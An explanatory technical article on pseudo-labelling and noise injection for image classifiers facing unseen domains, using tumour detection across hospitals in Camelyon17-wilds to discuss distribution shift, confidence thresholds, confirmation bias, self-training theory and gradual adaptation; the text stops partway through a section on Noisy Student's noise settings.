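# Pseudo-labelling, noise injection and safety-relevant failures on unseen input domains

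## What pseudo-labelling, noise injection and unseen domains are

Pseudo-labelling is a machine-learning technique in which a model predicts labels for data that no person has labelled, and a model then trains on those predictions as if they were correct. Noise injection means randomly disturbing a model's inputs or internal units during training. A domain is a source of inputs with its own statistical properties, such as a particular hospital, camera or city. A domain is unseen if training used no data from it, labelled or unlabelled. Practitioners often combine pseudo-labelling and noise injection, especially in image recognition, partly to save the cost of labelling and partly in the hope that the model will work on unseen domains.

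### Tumour detection across five hospitals

Pathologists check whether breast cancer has spread by examining thin sections of lymph node. Laboratories first stain the tissue to make its structures visible, and the colours vary between laboratories. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built a test of this problem, Camelyon17-wilds, as one of the ten datasets in *WILDS*, all with shifts that arise in real applications. A model receives a patch of 96 by 96 pixels from a scanned slide and must decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain at least one tumour pixel. Pathologists made the labels by outlining the tumours on 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals.

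Three of the hospitals supply the training set of 302,436 patches. A fourth supplies 34,904 patches that developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The fifth supplies the 85,054 test patches, and Koh and colleagues picked it because its patches looked the most distinctive. They also balanced the data so that half the patches in every split contain tumour. The slides come from a medical-imaging challenge that included all five hospitals in both its training and test data, so it could not show how well a model performs at a new hospital.

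### How distributions shift

X denotes an input (here a patch) and Y its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of patch and label occurs. Training data come from the source distribution, and the data the model is used on come from the target distribution. Data from the source distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). Any difference between source and target is a distribution shift. P(X,Y) equals both P(Y|X)P(X) and P(X|Y)P(Y), where the bar means "given", so a shift can come from changes in different factors. The definitions below follow *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026).

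In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between source and target, while P(Y|X) stays the same. The fifth hospital's stain is roughly such a case. It gives the patches colours that are rare in the training set, but a pathologist would still outline the same tissue as tumour.

In label shift, the label frequencies P(Y) change while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, tumours look the same but become more or less common. Camelyon17-wilds has this kind of shift built in. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) reports that half of the dataset's labelled patches contain tumour, whereas about 95% of the patches on an actual slide contain none.

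Label shift changes how likely a patch with a given appearance is to contain tumour. Suppose an appearance is nine times as common among tumour patches as among normal ones. In balanced training data, a patch with that appearance has a 90% probability of being tumour. On a real slide, where 5% of patches contain tumour, the probability is only about 32%. A model whose confidence was right in training is therefore badly overconfident about tumours on the slide. Correcting this is fairly easy if someone knows the new label frequencies, for instance from an epidemiological study. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes weighting each training example by the ratio of its label's target frequency to its source frequency.

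Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), caused by a change in what the label means. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a change in the threshold above which a measured value counts as positive. Suppose a sixth hospital called a patch positive only if tumour filled a tenth of its centre. The images would be the same, but many of the correct labels would differ. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to such a change without assumptions about how the definitions differ, and suggest that experts may have to relabel part of the data. Pseudo-labels can't replace this relabelling, because a model that learned the old rule will apply it to the new hospital's images, however many there are.

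Real sites seldom differ in only one respect. A new hospital may have older or sicker patients as well as a different stain. The categories also overlap. Abdelsamea and colleagues add conditional shift, in which P(X|Y) changes because the same disease looks different, and they cite scanners as a cause of both conditional and covariate shift. Scanners can cause both because a scanner that alters all images also alters the images of tumours. Castro and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by distinguishing the tissue from its image. They use the term acquisition shift when the same anatomy yields a different image, which describes staining differences well.

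### Ordinary training, guessed labels and noise

The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function ℓ measures how wrong a prediction f(x) is when the true label is y, and ERM looks for the model f with the smallest average loss over the n labelled training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(y, f(x)). ERM has strong theoretical guarantees if future examples come independently from the same distribution as the training examples, but it can fail if the distribution shifts. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives the example of self-driving cars, where such a failure can kill people. ERM is still the baseline against which researchers measure other methods, and it is hard to beat.

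Pseudo-labelling creates additional training examples from unlabelled data. A teacher, typically a model already trained on the human-labelled data, predicts a label for each unlabelled input, called a pseudo-label. A student then trains on the pseudo-labelled inputs, usually together with the human-labelled ones. If the teacher is the student itself or an earlier version of it, the procedure is called self-training.

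Pseudo-labels give the student no information about labels that the teacher did not already have. They do let it train on a wider range of inputs, but these help only if they carry some information about where the classes divide. Castro and colleagues describe the usual assumption that similar images tend to share a label and form dense clusters, with the boundary between classes running through the sparse region between them. They doubt that this holds when the annotation is produced from the image, as when an expert draws outlines on a scan, because the distribution of scans may then contain no information about how the expert labels them. The Camelyon17 outlines are annotations of this kind. Castro and colleagues accept that unlabelled data can still help in practice by stabilising an imperfect model, and they say the question should be tested by experiment.

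Noise injection randomly alters the inputs or the network during training. A training program might randomly shift the colours of every patch but keep its label, so that the model learns to give the same answer across many colours. Sagawa and colleagues point out that this colour jitter imitates the staining differences between hospitals. Developers can also add noise inside the network, for example by switching off random units. When they combine noise with pseudo-labels, the teacher commonly labels a clean or lightly disturbed image, and the student is trained to reproduce that label from a heavily disturbed version.

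### Adapting to a hospital, or generalising to one

Domain adaptation trains a model using unlabelled inputs from the domain where it will be used, while domain generalisation trains without any such inputs. An early paper on domain generalisation, *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013), describes it as transfer learning without knowledge of the target task during training. Koh and colleagues treat the training data as a weighted mixture of domains and define domain generalisation as the case where every test domain has a training weight of zero. They contrast this with subpopulation shift, where all test domains appear in training but in different proportions, and the usual measure is accuracy on the domain where the model does worst.

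Published scores for adaptation and generalisation are easy to confuse, because researchers call the test set out-of-distribution in both cases. Sagawa and colleagues extended eight of the ten datasets with unlabelled data. For Camelyon17-wilds they added 2,999,307 patches from further slides of the same five hospitals, including 600,030 from the fifth, the test hospital. Their experiments used unlabelled target data wherever it existed. This doesn't expose any test labels, and the unlabelled slides are separate from the labelled ones. But a student trained on the test hospital's patches has adjusted to that hospital's stain, scanner and patients, so its score there measures adaptation.

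That score can help a hospital with an archive of unlabelled slides judge whether a model will work there after training on the archive. It is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a sixth hospital that supplied no images. To measure that, an evaluator must keep the fifth hospital's images out of training altogether or test on a sixth hospital. In the same benchmark's wildlife dataset, the additional photographs come from 3,215 cameras outside the test set, so the test cameras remain unseen. The second version of WILDS kept the same labelled data and metrics, so scores from both settings can appear side by side. Sagawa and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which unlabelled data they used, and readers should check for that statement before comparing two scores.

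Even a little training data from the test hospital can improve accuracy there. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set, ERM's average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, though results varied widely between runs. That slide was labelled, so the gain can't be used to estimate the effect of unlabelled images.

### Why a claim of robustness must name the shift

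No training method can protect a model against every shift. For example, two hospitals might both produce patches in a colour that no training slide contained, but the patches are tumour in one hospital and normal tissue in the other. Whatever the model predicts for this colour will be right in one hospital and wrong in the other, and the training data doesn't indicate which hospital the model will encounter. Castro and colleagues call learning from the training set "arguably pointless" when there are no limits on how the domains may differ.

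Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) turned this intuition into a proof in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*. They study representations, the internal features that a model computes from an input before it predicts a label. They consider an idealised learner that knows the whole source distribution, so more source data could not help it, and compare its features with a constant representation, which maps every input to the same value. For every target domain outside the source's range where the learned features do better than the constant, there are many where they do worse.

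Unlabelled target images do not remove the difficulty in general. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems on learners that have such images. In one, P(Y|X) is the same in both domains and some single classifier would do well on both, yet the learner's error can still exceed one half with probability greater than one half. The learner can also fail when the assumption of a good common classifier is replaced by the assumption that the two input distributions are close.

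These theorems allow for targets that no actual hospital resembles. In real hospitals, dyes, scanners and patients vary within limits. Koh and colleagues relied on this when they put several hospitals into the training set, so that a method could learn which properties tend to change between sites. What it learns applies to that family of changes and perhaps to no other. They cite models that withstand artificial image corruptions but not a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on standard photographs but consistently harmed it on satellite images. Calling a model "robust" therefore means little without a testable description of the change and the data, such as "robust to staining differences between Dutch hospitals, on lymph-node sections".

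### When an error is dangerous

Camelyon17-wilds scores models by accuracy, the share of patches they classify correctly, so every mistake counts equally. A false alarm makes a pathologist spend some time looking at healthy tissue. If the model misses a tumour, doctors may not realise how far the patient's cancer has spread. Only the missed tumour is likely to be a safety-relevant failure, meaning an error that can cause serious harm when the system is used.

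Two invented models illustrate how much the two notions can differ. Both make 100 errors on a balanced set of 1,000 patches, but model A's errors are mostly false alarms and model B's are mostly misses. The lower half of the table applies the same error rates to 1,000 patches with the class proportions of a real slide.

| Model and test data | Missed tumours | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
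| A, 500 tumour and 500 normal patches | 10 | 90 | 90.0% |
| B, 500 tumour and 500 normal patches | 90 | 10 | 90.0% |
| A, 50 tumour and 950 normal patches | 1 | 171 | 82.8% |
| B, 50 tumour and 950 normal patches | 9 | 19 | 97.2% |

The models tie on the balanced test. On realistic proportions, model B scores far higher, although it misses nine times as many tumours. A program that called every patch normal would score 95%, also beating model A. The models are the same in both halves of the table, so only the label frequencies change the scores. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns of this effect for accuracy and for the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, and finds that both are among the most common metrics in medical image analysis.

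Counting missed patches separately is better, but some misses are more serious than others. If the model flags ninety of a hundred tumour patches on a slide, the pathologist will still see the cancer, but if it misses the only tumour patch, the patient's result is wrong. The model's confidence matters too. A doubtful prediction can go to a person for review, while an error made with high confidence, called a silent failure, alerts neither a person nor an automatic check.

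A team that wants to use pseudo-labels and noise for such a detector must first decide which of the teacher's predictions are good enough to train on. Next it chooses noise that resembles the differences it expects between sites. It then tests the student on a hospital whose data was not used in training, and checks dangerous failures separately from the overall score. Once the detector is in use, the team monitors it for shifts that the test did not cover.

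## Producing pseudo-labels and limiting their errors

Before training a student on pseudo-labels, developers must decide how the teacher generates them, how often it revises them and which ones to discard. Three procedures from image recognition show the main options.

### Three procedures and their losses

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, used one network as both teacher and student. At every training step the network receives a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled ones. It predicts class probabilities for each unlabelled image, and the most probable class becomes the pseudo-label, however low its probability. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

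L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + α(t) · (1/n′) Σ ℓ(y′, f(x′)),

where the first sum runs over the n labelled images in the batch and the second over the n′ unlabelled images x′ with their pseudo-labels y′. Lee recomputed the pseudo-labels at every step, so an image's label can change many times during training.

The weight α(t) keeps poor early pseudo-labels from disrupting training. In the basic version it was zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data), rose steadily to 3 by epoch 600 and stayed there. Lee warns that too high a weight disturbs learning even on the labelled images, while too low a weight loses the benefit of the unlabelled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600 labelled images, and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000. The labelled, unlabelled and test digits all came from MNIST, so the experiment did not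 involve a new domain.

FixMatch also takes its labels from the network in training, but it adds a confidence threshold and uses two versions of each unlabelled image. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, made a weakly altered version w(u) of each image u, typically by flipping and shifting it, and a heavily distorted version s(u). Let q be the class probabilities the network predicts for w(u), and q̂ the most probable class. The network then has to predict q̂ from s(u), but only if its confidence in q̂ reached a threshold τ. The loss on a batch of m unlabelled images is

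ℓ_u = (1/m) Σ 1[max q ≥ τ] · H(q̂, p(s(u))).

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. H is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to q̂ for the input s(u). The total loss is ℓ_s + λℓ_u, where ℓ_s is the ordinary loss on labelled images and λ is a fixed weight. Sohn and colleagues did not need Lee's gradual increase in the weight, because few predictions pass the threshold early in training and so the second term starts small.

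Sohn and colleagues compared methods with the same code on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 250 labelled images, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 49.78% and FixMatch 5.07%. The confidence threshold probably explains little of this gap, because they describe plain pseudo-labelling as having one too, although they credit the method to Lee, whose version has no threshold. They call the use of two differently altered versions of each image crucial to FixMatch's success.

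Noisy Student separates the two models. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, proceeded as follows:

1. Train a teacher on the n labelled images until it has converged.
2. Turn off the teacher's noise and let it label m clean unlabelled images, which gives ỹ = f(x̃) for each image x̃.
3. Train a student of equal or larger size, with noise, to minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(y, f_noised(x)) + (1/m) Σ ℓ(ỹ, f_noised(x̃)).
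4. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2.

A pseudo-label therefore stays fixed throughout a student's training. Xie and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their largest network, EfficientNet-L2, reached 85.5% accuracy with human labels alone. Three rounds of Noisy Student raised this to 87.6%, 88.1% and then 88.4%. The third round also doubled the proportion of unlabelled images in each batch, so better pseudo-labels may account for only part of the last gain.

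### A worked filter

The unlabelled images for Noisy Student came from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million photographs. JFT has labels of its own, which Xie and colleagues ignored. Many of the photographs show nothing that belongs to any ImageNet class, so a teacher forced to choose among the 1,000 classes would label them wrongly whatever it chose. The filter works like this:

1. A small network trained on ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0, predicts a class for every photograph.
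2. The program discards every photograph for which the network's confidence is 0.3 or lower.
3. In each class it keeps at most the 130,000 photographs with the highest confidence.
4. If a class has fewer than 130,000, the program duplicates some at random until it has that many.

The result is 1,000 × 130,000 = 130 million training images, of which 81 million are unique. The small network only selects the images. The current teacher, which is larger and more accurate, produces the training labels.

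Whether a threshold of 0.3 is suitable depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a uniform prediction gives each class a probability of 0.001, so 0.3 is far above chance. With two classes, as in a tumour detector, the more probable class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.3 would remove no pseudo-labels.

Xie and colleagues did not tune these settings much and describe the method as highly robust to them. One of their ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a method) suggests that a team with many unlabelled images can discard most of them with little loss of accuracy. A medium-sized network, EfficientNet-B4, scored 84.0% with the full set and 83.9% with a random 1/16 of it. With only 1/128 of the set, it scored 83.4%, little more than the 83.2% it reached without unlabelled images.

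Human labels matter more than pseudo-labels. An EfficientNet-B0 trained only on pseudo-labelled images reached 72.6%, against 77.3% when trained only on human-labelled ones. Training on both together gave 77.9%, slightly better than training on the pseudo-labels first and the human labels afterwards (77.5%). The human-labelled images should therefore stay in every round of training.

### Hard or soft labels

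A hard label names one class, while a soft label keeps the teacher's probabilities, for example 60% tumour and 40% normal. Keeping this uncertainty should help when an image fits no class well. Xie and colleagues tested this by sorting unlabelled photographs into bands by the teacher's confidence and training a separate student on 1.3 million photographs from each band. With high-confidence photographs, both kinds of label improved accuracy considerably. With low-confidence ones, hard labels could reduce accuracy, while soft labels did not. These tests used small teachers. With a larger teacher, hard labels did as well as soft labels or slightly better, and Xie and colleagues recommend choosing between them case by case.

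The argument for hard labels is that training on soft ones may leave the student unchanged. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, it already predicts the teacher's probabilities, so its loss is already at its minimum. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved this for self-training without noise. They also compared the two kinds of label on data that change gradually from source to target. On rotating digits, hard labels gave 83.8% accuracy on the target and soft labels 44.1%. On school portraits taken over several decades and classified by gender, the figures were 82.6% and 80.1%.

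The two sets of results are compatible. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, every image belonged to one of the classes, and the classifier had to move its boundary as the images changed, which hard labels push it to do. Many JFT photographs belonged to none of the classes, so any hard label for them was wrong. A hospital that collects only lymph-node patches is closer to the situation in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, unless its archive also holds blurred scans or other tissue.

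The choice between hard and soft labels may hardly matter when the confidence threshold is strict. Sohn and colleagues tried an intermediate kind of label, made by sharpening the predicted probabilities towards the most likely class. When they used a confidence threshold, they found no significant difference between these labels and hard labels.

### How strict the threshold should be

A higher threshold gives fewer but more accurate pseudo-labels. Sohn and colleagues measured the trade-off on a single set of 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images. The middle columns of the table describe the unlabelled images at the end of training.

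| Threshold τ | Share of images kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.00% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.90 | 99.21% | 3.85% | 4.90% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. Their results support this conclusion, since raising the confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 reduces the test error by about a quarter. The differences among the higher thresholds are too small to show which is best. When they repeated FixMatch on five different sets of 250 labelled images, its error had a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points, which is larger than the gap in error between thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. They also used lower thresholds on ImageNet, 0.7 in one experiment and 0.9 in another, so 0.95 is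 not a universal setting.

In the bottom row, 2.06% of the labels with confidence above 0.99 were wrong, whereas at most 1% would have been if the confidences were accurate. This happened even though the unlabelled images came from the same dataset as the labelled ones, and the discrepancy could be larger at a new hospital. Relying on confidence to catch errors is therefore risky, because a threshold removes only the errors to which the teacher assigns low confidence.

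### Balancing the classes

A threshold tends to keep more images from classes that are easy for the teacher, and balancing compensates for this. Noisy Student caps the number of images in large classes and duplicates images in small ones. Without this step, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 77.6% for EfficientNet-B0 and from 79.9% to 79.6% for EfficientNet-B1, while EfficientNet-B3 stayed at 82.1%. These effects are small, and Xie and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

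Distribution alignment, which Sohn and colleagues tested as an addition to FixMatch, changes the predictions instead of the set of images. It multiplies each predicted class probability by the class's frequency in the labelled data, divides it by the average probability the model has recently given that class on unlabelled data, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the model predicts "cat" too rarely, alignment raises the probability of "cat" for every image. On CIFAR-100, with four labelled images for each of its 100 classes, alignment cut the error from 49.95% to 40.14%. On ImageNet with 1% of the labels, FixMatch did not train well without it.

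Both techniques assume that each class is as common in the unlabelled data as in the labelled data. Label shift breaks this assumption, for example between the balanced patches of Camelyon17-wilds and actual slides. Suppose a model correctly gives tumour an average probability of 5% on unlabelled slides. Alignment would then multiply every tumour probability by 0.50/0.05 = 10 and every normal probability by 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.53. After the two are rescaled to sum to 1, a patch's tumour probability would rise from 10% to 68%, turning a correct label of "normal" into a false alarm. A team should align to the class frequencies it expects at the new site if it has a reliable estimate of them, and otherwise leave alignment out.

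### Teacher size and update speed

A more accurate teacher makes fewer mistakes for the student to copy. Xie and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, first with a teacher of the same size as the student and then with their best EfficientNet-L2. Accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points higher with the better teacher. EfficientNet-B4, for instance, rose from 84.4% to 85.3%. The teacher may not account for all of the gain, because the students of the large teacher also trained with milder image distortions.

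With an EfficientNet-B0 teacher, a B0 student reached 77.9% and a larger B1 student reached 79.5%. This is weaker evidence for using a larger student than it seems, because B1 already scores 79.2% with human labels alone. Most of its advantage therefore came from its size rather than the pseudo-labels. With a B1 teacher, the B1 student reached 79.9%.

The procedures differ most in how often the labels change. Recomputing the labels at every step lets them improve as soon as the network does and avoids training a separate teacher, but the early labels come from an inaccurate network. Xie and colleagues say that methods of this kind worked less well on ImageNet in preliminary experiments, but they publish no figures for that comparison.

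Sohn and colleagues' results include a closer test of update speed, though they didn't design it as one. Two of the older methods they ran, the Π-Model and Mean Teacher, train a network to give similar predictions for two mildly altered versions of an image. In the Π-Model, the current network produces the target. In Mean Teacher, the target comes from a running average of the network's past weights, which changes more slowly. With 250 labelled images, Mean Teacher reduced the error from the Π-Model's 54.26% to 32.32% on CIFAR-10, and from 18.96% to 3.57% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With 10,000 labels on CIFAR-100, where the early network is presumably better, the error fell by only about two points. Slow updates seem most valuable when human labels are scarce. They aren't the only way to reduce error, however, since FixMatch did far better than Mean Teacher on CIFAR-10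 while updating its labels at every step.

Training each student from scratch may also help. Xie and colleagues found that a student that started from its teacher's weights could fail to improve on its teacher. One such student stayed at its teacher's accuracy of 86.4%, while a student trained from scratch reached 86.9%.

### How a student learns its teacher's mistakes

In pseudo-labelling, confirmation bias means that a model trains on its own wrong labels and becomes more confident in them. Suppose a teacher labels a tumour patch as normal with 0.96 confidence. The label passes a threshold of 0.95, and the student learns to label similar patches as normal. If the student becomes the next teacher, it may label the same patch as normal with 0.99 confidence. Later rounds will not correct the mistake unless other examples contradict it.

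Training on hard pseudo-labels raises confidence whether or not the labels are right. Lee shows that his method amounts to entropy regularisation, which penalises a network for uncertain predictions on unlabelled data. In his digit experiment, the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 0.0349 to 0.0067 on the unlabelled images and from 0.0317 to 0.0114 on the test images. This was harmless because accuracy also improved. Where the labels are wrong, the same training can make the network confident in errors it was previously unsure about, so low confidence no longer flags them.

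A confidence threshold can even make the dangerous errors more common among the labels it keeps. In an invented example, a new hospital supplies 1,000 tumour patches and 1,000 normal ones. The teacher labels 500 of the tumour patches as normal and labels all the other patches correctly. The threshold then removes 600 patches.

| | All pseudo-labels | Kept by the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours labelled normal | 500 | 250 |
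| Tumours labelled tumour | 500 | 200 |
| Normal patches labelled normal | 1,000 | 950 |
| Label accuracy | 75% | 82% |
| Share of tumours labelled normal | 50% | 56% |

The filter raises label accuracy by seven points because it keeps nearly all the normal patches, whose labels were right from the start. Labels on tumour patches become less accurate, since the filter keeps half of the wrong ones and only 40% of the right ones. This happens if the teacher is more certain about the tumours it misses than about those it finds, perhaps because the new stain makes some tumours look like ordinary tissue from the training hospitals.

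Balancing the classes would only partly help. The kept set has 1,200 patches labelled normal and 200 labelled tumour, so a program could include each of the 200 six times. With the repeats counted, only 17% of the tumour examples would be labelled normal. But the 250 missed tumours would still be in the training set as normal tissue. If they look different from the 200 that the teacher labelled correctly, the student would have no correctly labelled examples of their kind to learn from.

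A team can look for this problem by running the teacher and the filter on labelled data from a hospital the teacher has not seen, then counting how many correct and incorrect labels the filter keeps in each class. Neither label accuracy alone nor the teacher's confidence can reveal it. The result may not carry over to the next hospital, but if the filter discards correctly labelled tumours at one site, there is reason to suspect it will do so at another.

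### When a student can correct its teacher

Students often become more accurate than their teachers, as in Noisy Student, although they receive no new human labels. Theorists know some conditions under which this works for simple models. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes a result for linear classifiers with two classes. Given a suitable starting point and enough unlabelled examples, self-training finds the true classifier from fewer observations than it would need without unlabelled data.

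Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) extended the theory to deep networks in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. Their result concerns domain adaptation, so it gives no guarantee for a hospital that supplied no images.

The idea is that correctly labelled images can outweigh similar images with wrong labels. Wei and colleagues define a set of permitted changes to an image, such as small shifts in colour. Two images are neighbours if permitted changes can turn both into the same image. The theory then relies on two properties.

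Expansion means that small groups of images have many neighbours. Let P_i be the distribution of images in class i, V a group of images with P_i(V) ≤ a, and N(V) the group V together with all its neighbours. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c·P_i(V), 1} for every such V. With c = 4, for example, any group that makes up 5% of the tumours has a neighbourhood that covers at least 20% of them.

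Separation means that permitted changes rarely turn an image of one class into an image of another. Wei and colleagues write μ for the share of images that these changes can turn into images of another class.

The theorem also limits the teacher's errors. Let ā be the share of wrong pseudo-labels in the class where the teacher does worst. This share must be below one third, and groups up to that size must expand by a factor c̄ greater than 3. The student must minimise a loss that rewards both agreement with the pseudo-labels and equal predictions on neighbouring images. Its error then satisfies

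Err(student) ≤ 2/(c − 1) · Err(teacher) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ, where c = min{1/ā, c̄}.

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of each class and c̄ is 9. The neighbourhood of the mistakes in a class then covers at least 90% of the class, and at least 80% of the class consists of neighbours with correct labels. A student that gives neighbours the same answer cannot keep all the mistakes without contradicting those correct labels, so it has a lower loss if it corrects the mistakes. The formula guarantees that the student's error is at most 2.5% plus 2.25μ, about a quarter of the teacher's error if μ is tiny. If c is barely above 3, the first factor is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees almost no improvement.

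This theorem does not cover the invented hospital, because the teacher mislabels half of the tumours and the limit is one third. The limit applies to each class separately, so it is not enough that the teacher's overall error of 25% is below one third.

A low error rate in every class is not enough either. If 5% of the tumours belong to a rare type that no permitted change connects with other tumours, they have only each other as neighbours, and the group doesn't expand. If the teacher labels them all normal, a student can repeat every one of those errors and still give neighbours the same label. This may be the theory's most important limit for a medical system, since a confident mistake is likely to go unnoticed when the kind of case is rare and unfamiliar.

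Developers can't easily check whether their data satisfy the expansion assumption. It concerns the whole distribution, and Wei and colleagues do not expect it to hold among the training images alone, which lie too far apart. To test whether the assumption is realistic, they searched a generative model's distribution and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. This supports the assumption for that model's images but doesn't show whether it holds for tissue images from a new hospital.

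Stronger image changes give each image more neighbours and so increase expansion. If they are strong enough to make a tumour patch look like normal tissue, they also increase μ, which weakens the guarantee.

### Large shifts and small steps

If the shift is large, the teacher may mislabel most of the new data, leaving too few correct labels to offset the wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues construct an example in which a classifier makes no mistakes on the source and gets every example wrong on the target. Self-training on the target does not help, because the student learns from labels that are all wrong. This happens even though some classifier separates the classes perfectly in each domain.

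Unlabelled data from intermediate stages of a domain shift can help. Suppose a laboratory's stain has drifted over twenty years and the archive holds unlabelled slides from each year. A model trained on labelled slides from the first year can label slides from the second, a student trained on those labels can label slides from the third, and so on. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes this as h_t = ST(h_{t−1}, S_t), where ST stands for self-training, S_t is the unlabelled data from step t, and h_t is the model after that step.

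The main theorem covers linear classifiers with two classes. Its assumptions are that some classifier separates the classes well at every step, that the proportions of the classes stay the same, and that the data are not too large on average. The shift must also be small compared with the margin, the distance that the training tries to keep between the examples and the boundary. Kumar and colleagues measure the shift ρ by the greatest distance that any example must move to turn one step's distribution into the next, within each class. With a margin of 1/R, ρ must be less than 1/R. After one step of self-training the loss is then at most

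2/(1 − ρR) · (loss before the step) + α* + a sampling error,

where α* is the lowest loss that any permitted classifier could reach on the new data. The sampling error shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows. The loss is between 0 and 1, and it also penalises correct predictions that lie too close to the boundary.

Small steps avoid the total failure of a single jump, but errors can still build up over many steps. If each step shifts the data by half the margin, the bound grows by a factor of 4 per step, ignoring the other two terms. An initial loss of 1% can then become 4% after one step, 16% after two and 64% after three. This is a worst case, but Kumar and colleagues also construct data on which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled examples.

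Their experimental results were better than the worst case. The portrait classifier was trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 and tested on photographs from 1969 to 1973. The rotating digits started at angles of 0 to 5 degrees and ended at 55 to 60. The table gives accuracy on the final domain, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source images only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
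| Self-training directly on the target | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training step by step | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The third row also used the intermediate images, so the order of training explains the gain in the fourth. Kumar and colleagues also removed the 10% of images with the lowest-confidence labels at each step, but found similar results without this filter.

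The intermediate images must themselves change gradually. In another experiment, each step replaced some of the upright digits with digits turned by 55 to 60 degrees, and no digit had an angle in between. Step-by-step training reached 33.5%, about the same as the direct jump. Similarly, the gradual method would probably help little if a growing share of a new hospital's slides were mixed into the old ones, because each new slide would still differ just as much from those the first teacher was trained on.

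### Features that mislead at the new site

A model can also fail because it relies on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but has no inherent connection to it. Suppose pathologists at the training hospitals often marked tumours with ink, and some of the ink is visible in the patches. A teacher may then use both the tissue and the ink to predict the label. At a new hospital where ink marks appear at random, relying on the ink will cause mistakes.

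*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) shows that self-training on the new hospital's images can remove such a dependence. The theory requires that the correlation is absent from the target data, that the classes are well separated and that the source classifier is already fairly accurate. The paper's experiments support these conditions. Intuitively, random ink marks push some patches towards the boundary between the classes, which makes the model less certain about them. The self-training loss is lower when the model is more certain, so the model can reduce it by giving the ink less weight and the tissue more.

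If the teacher relies mostly on the ink, its pseudo-labels will mainly record where the ink is, and the student can become more certain by relying on it even more. The method also can't use the new hospital's data to correct this if that hospital marks its tumours in the same way. The student may then keep relying on the ink and score well there, and the mistakes will appear only at a hospital that doesn't use ink.

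## Choosing the noise added during training

Noise makes it harder for a student model to just copy its teacher, and the kind of noise affects which differences between sites the student learns to ignore.

### Input noise and model noise

Input noise changes the image before the network receives it. The simplest kind is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every pixel value. These numbers have a mean of zero, and their standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise. Other methods, called data augmentation, alter the picture as a whole. RandAugment, for example, randomly picks a few operations, such as rotating the image or changing its contrast, from a fixed list and applies them at a set magnitude. A student trained on rotated patches learns to ignore orientation, but not differences in colour.

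Model noise disturbs the network itself. Dropout sets each unit in a layer to zero with a fixed probability, redrawn at random at every training step. The student can't depend on any single unit, so it has to spread the evidence over several. Stochastic depth skips whole layers at random and passes their input on unchanged. Developers normally switch off both when the model makes predictions, and the full network then behaves roughly like an average of the many reduced networks used in training. Xie and colleagues therefore compare the teacher to an ensemble, a group of models that predict together. The student has to match that ensemble while running as a single reduced network.

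A team can use dropout on any kind of data, though it can't aim dropout at a particular stain or camera. Image alterations have no equally good counterpart for other kinds of data. Sagawa and colleagues found that the successful methods in their benchmark relied heavily on data augmentation, which is less developed for text and molecular graphs. Rotating a photograph of a fox still leaves a picture of a fox, but deleting "not" from a product review can reverse its meaning.

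### Noise in Noisy Student

Xie and colleagues used the same noise for their two largest networks, EfficientNet-B7 and EfficientNet-L2:

- Dropout switched off units in the final layer with a probability of 0.5.
- Stochastic depth kept the final layer with a probability of 0.8. For layer l of L, the probability was 1 − 0.2·l/L, so a layer halfway through the network survived 90% of the time.
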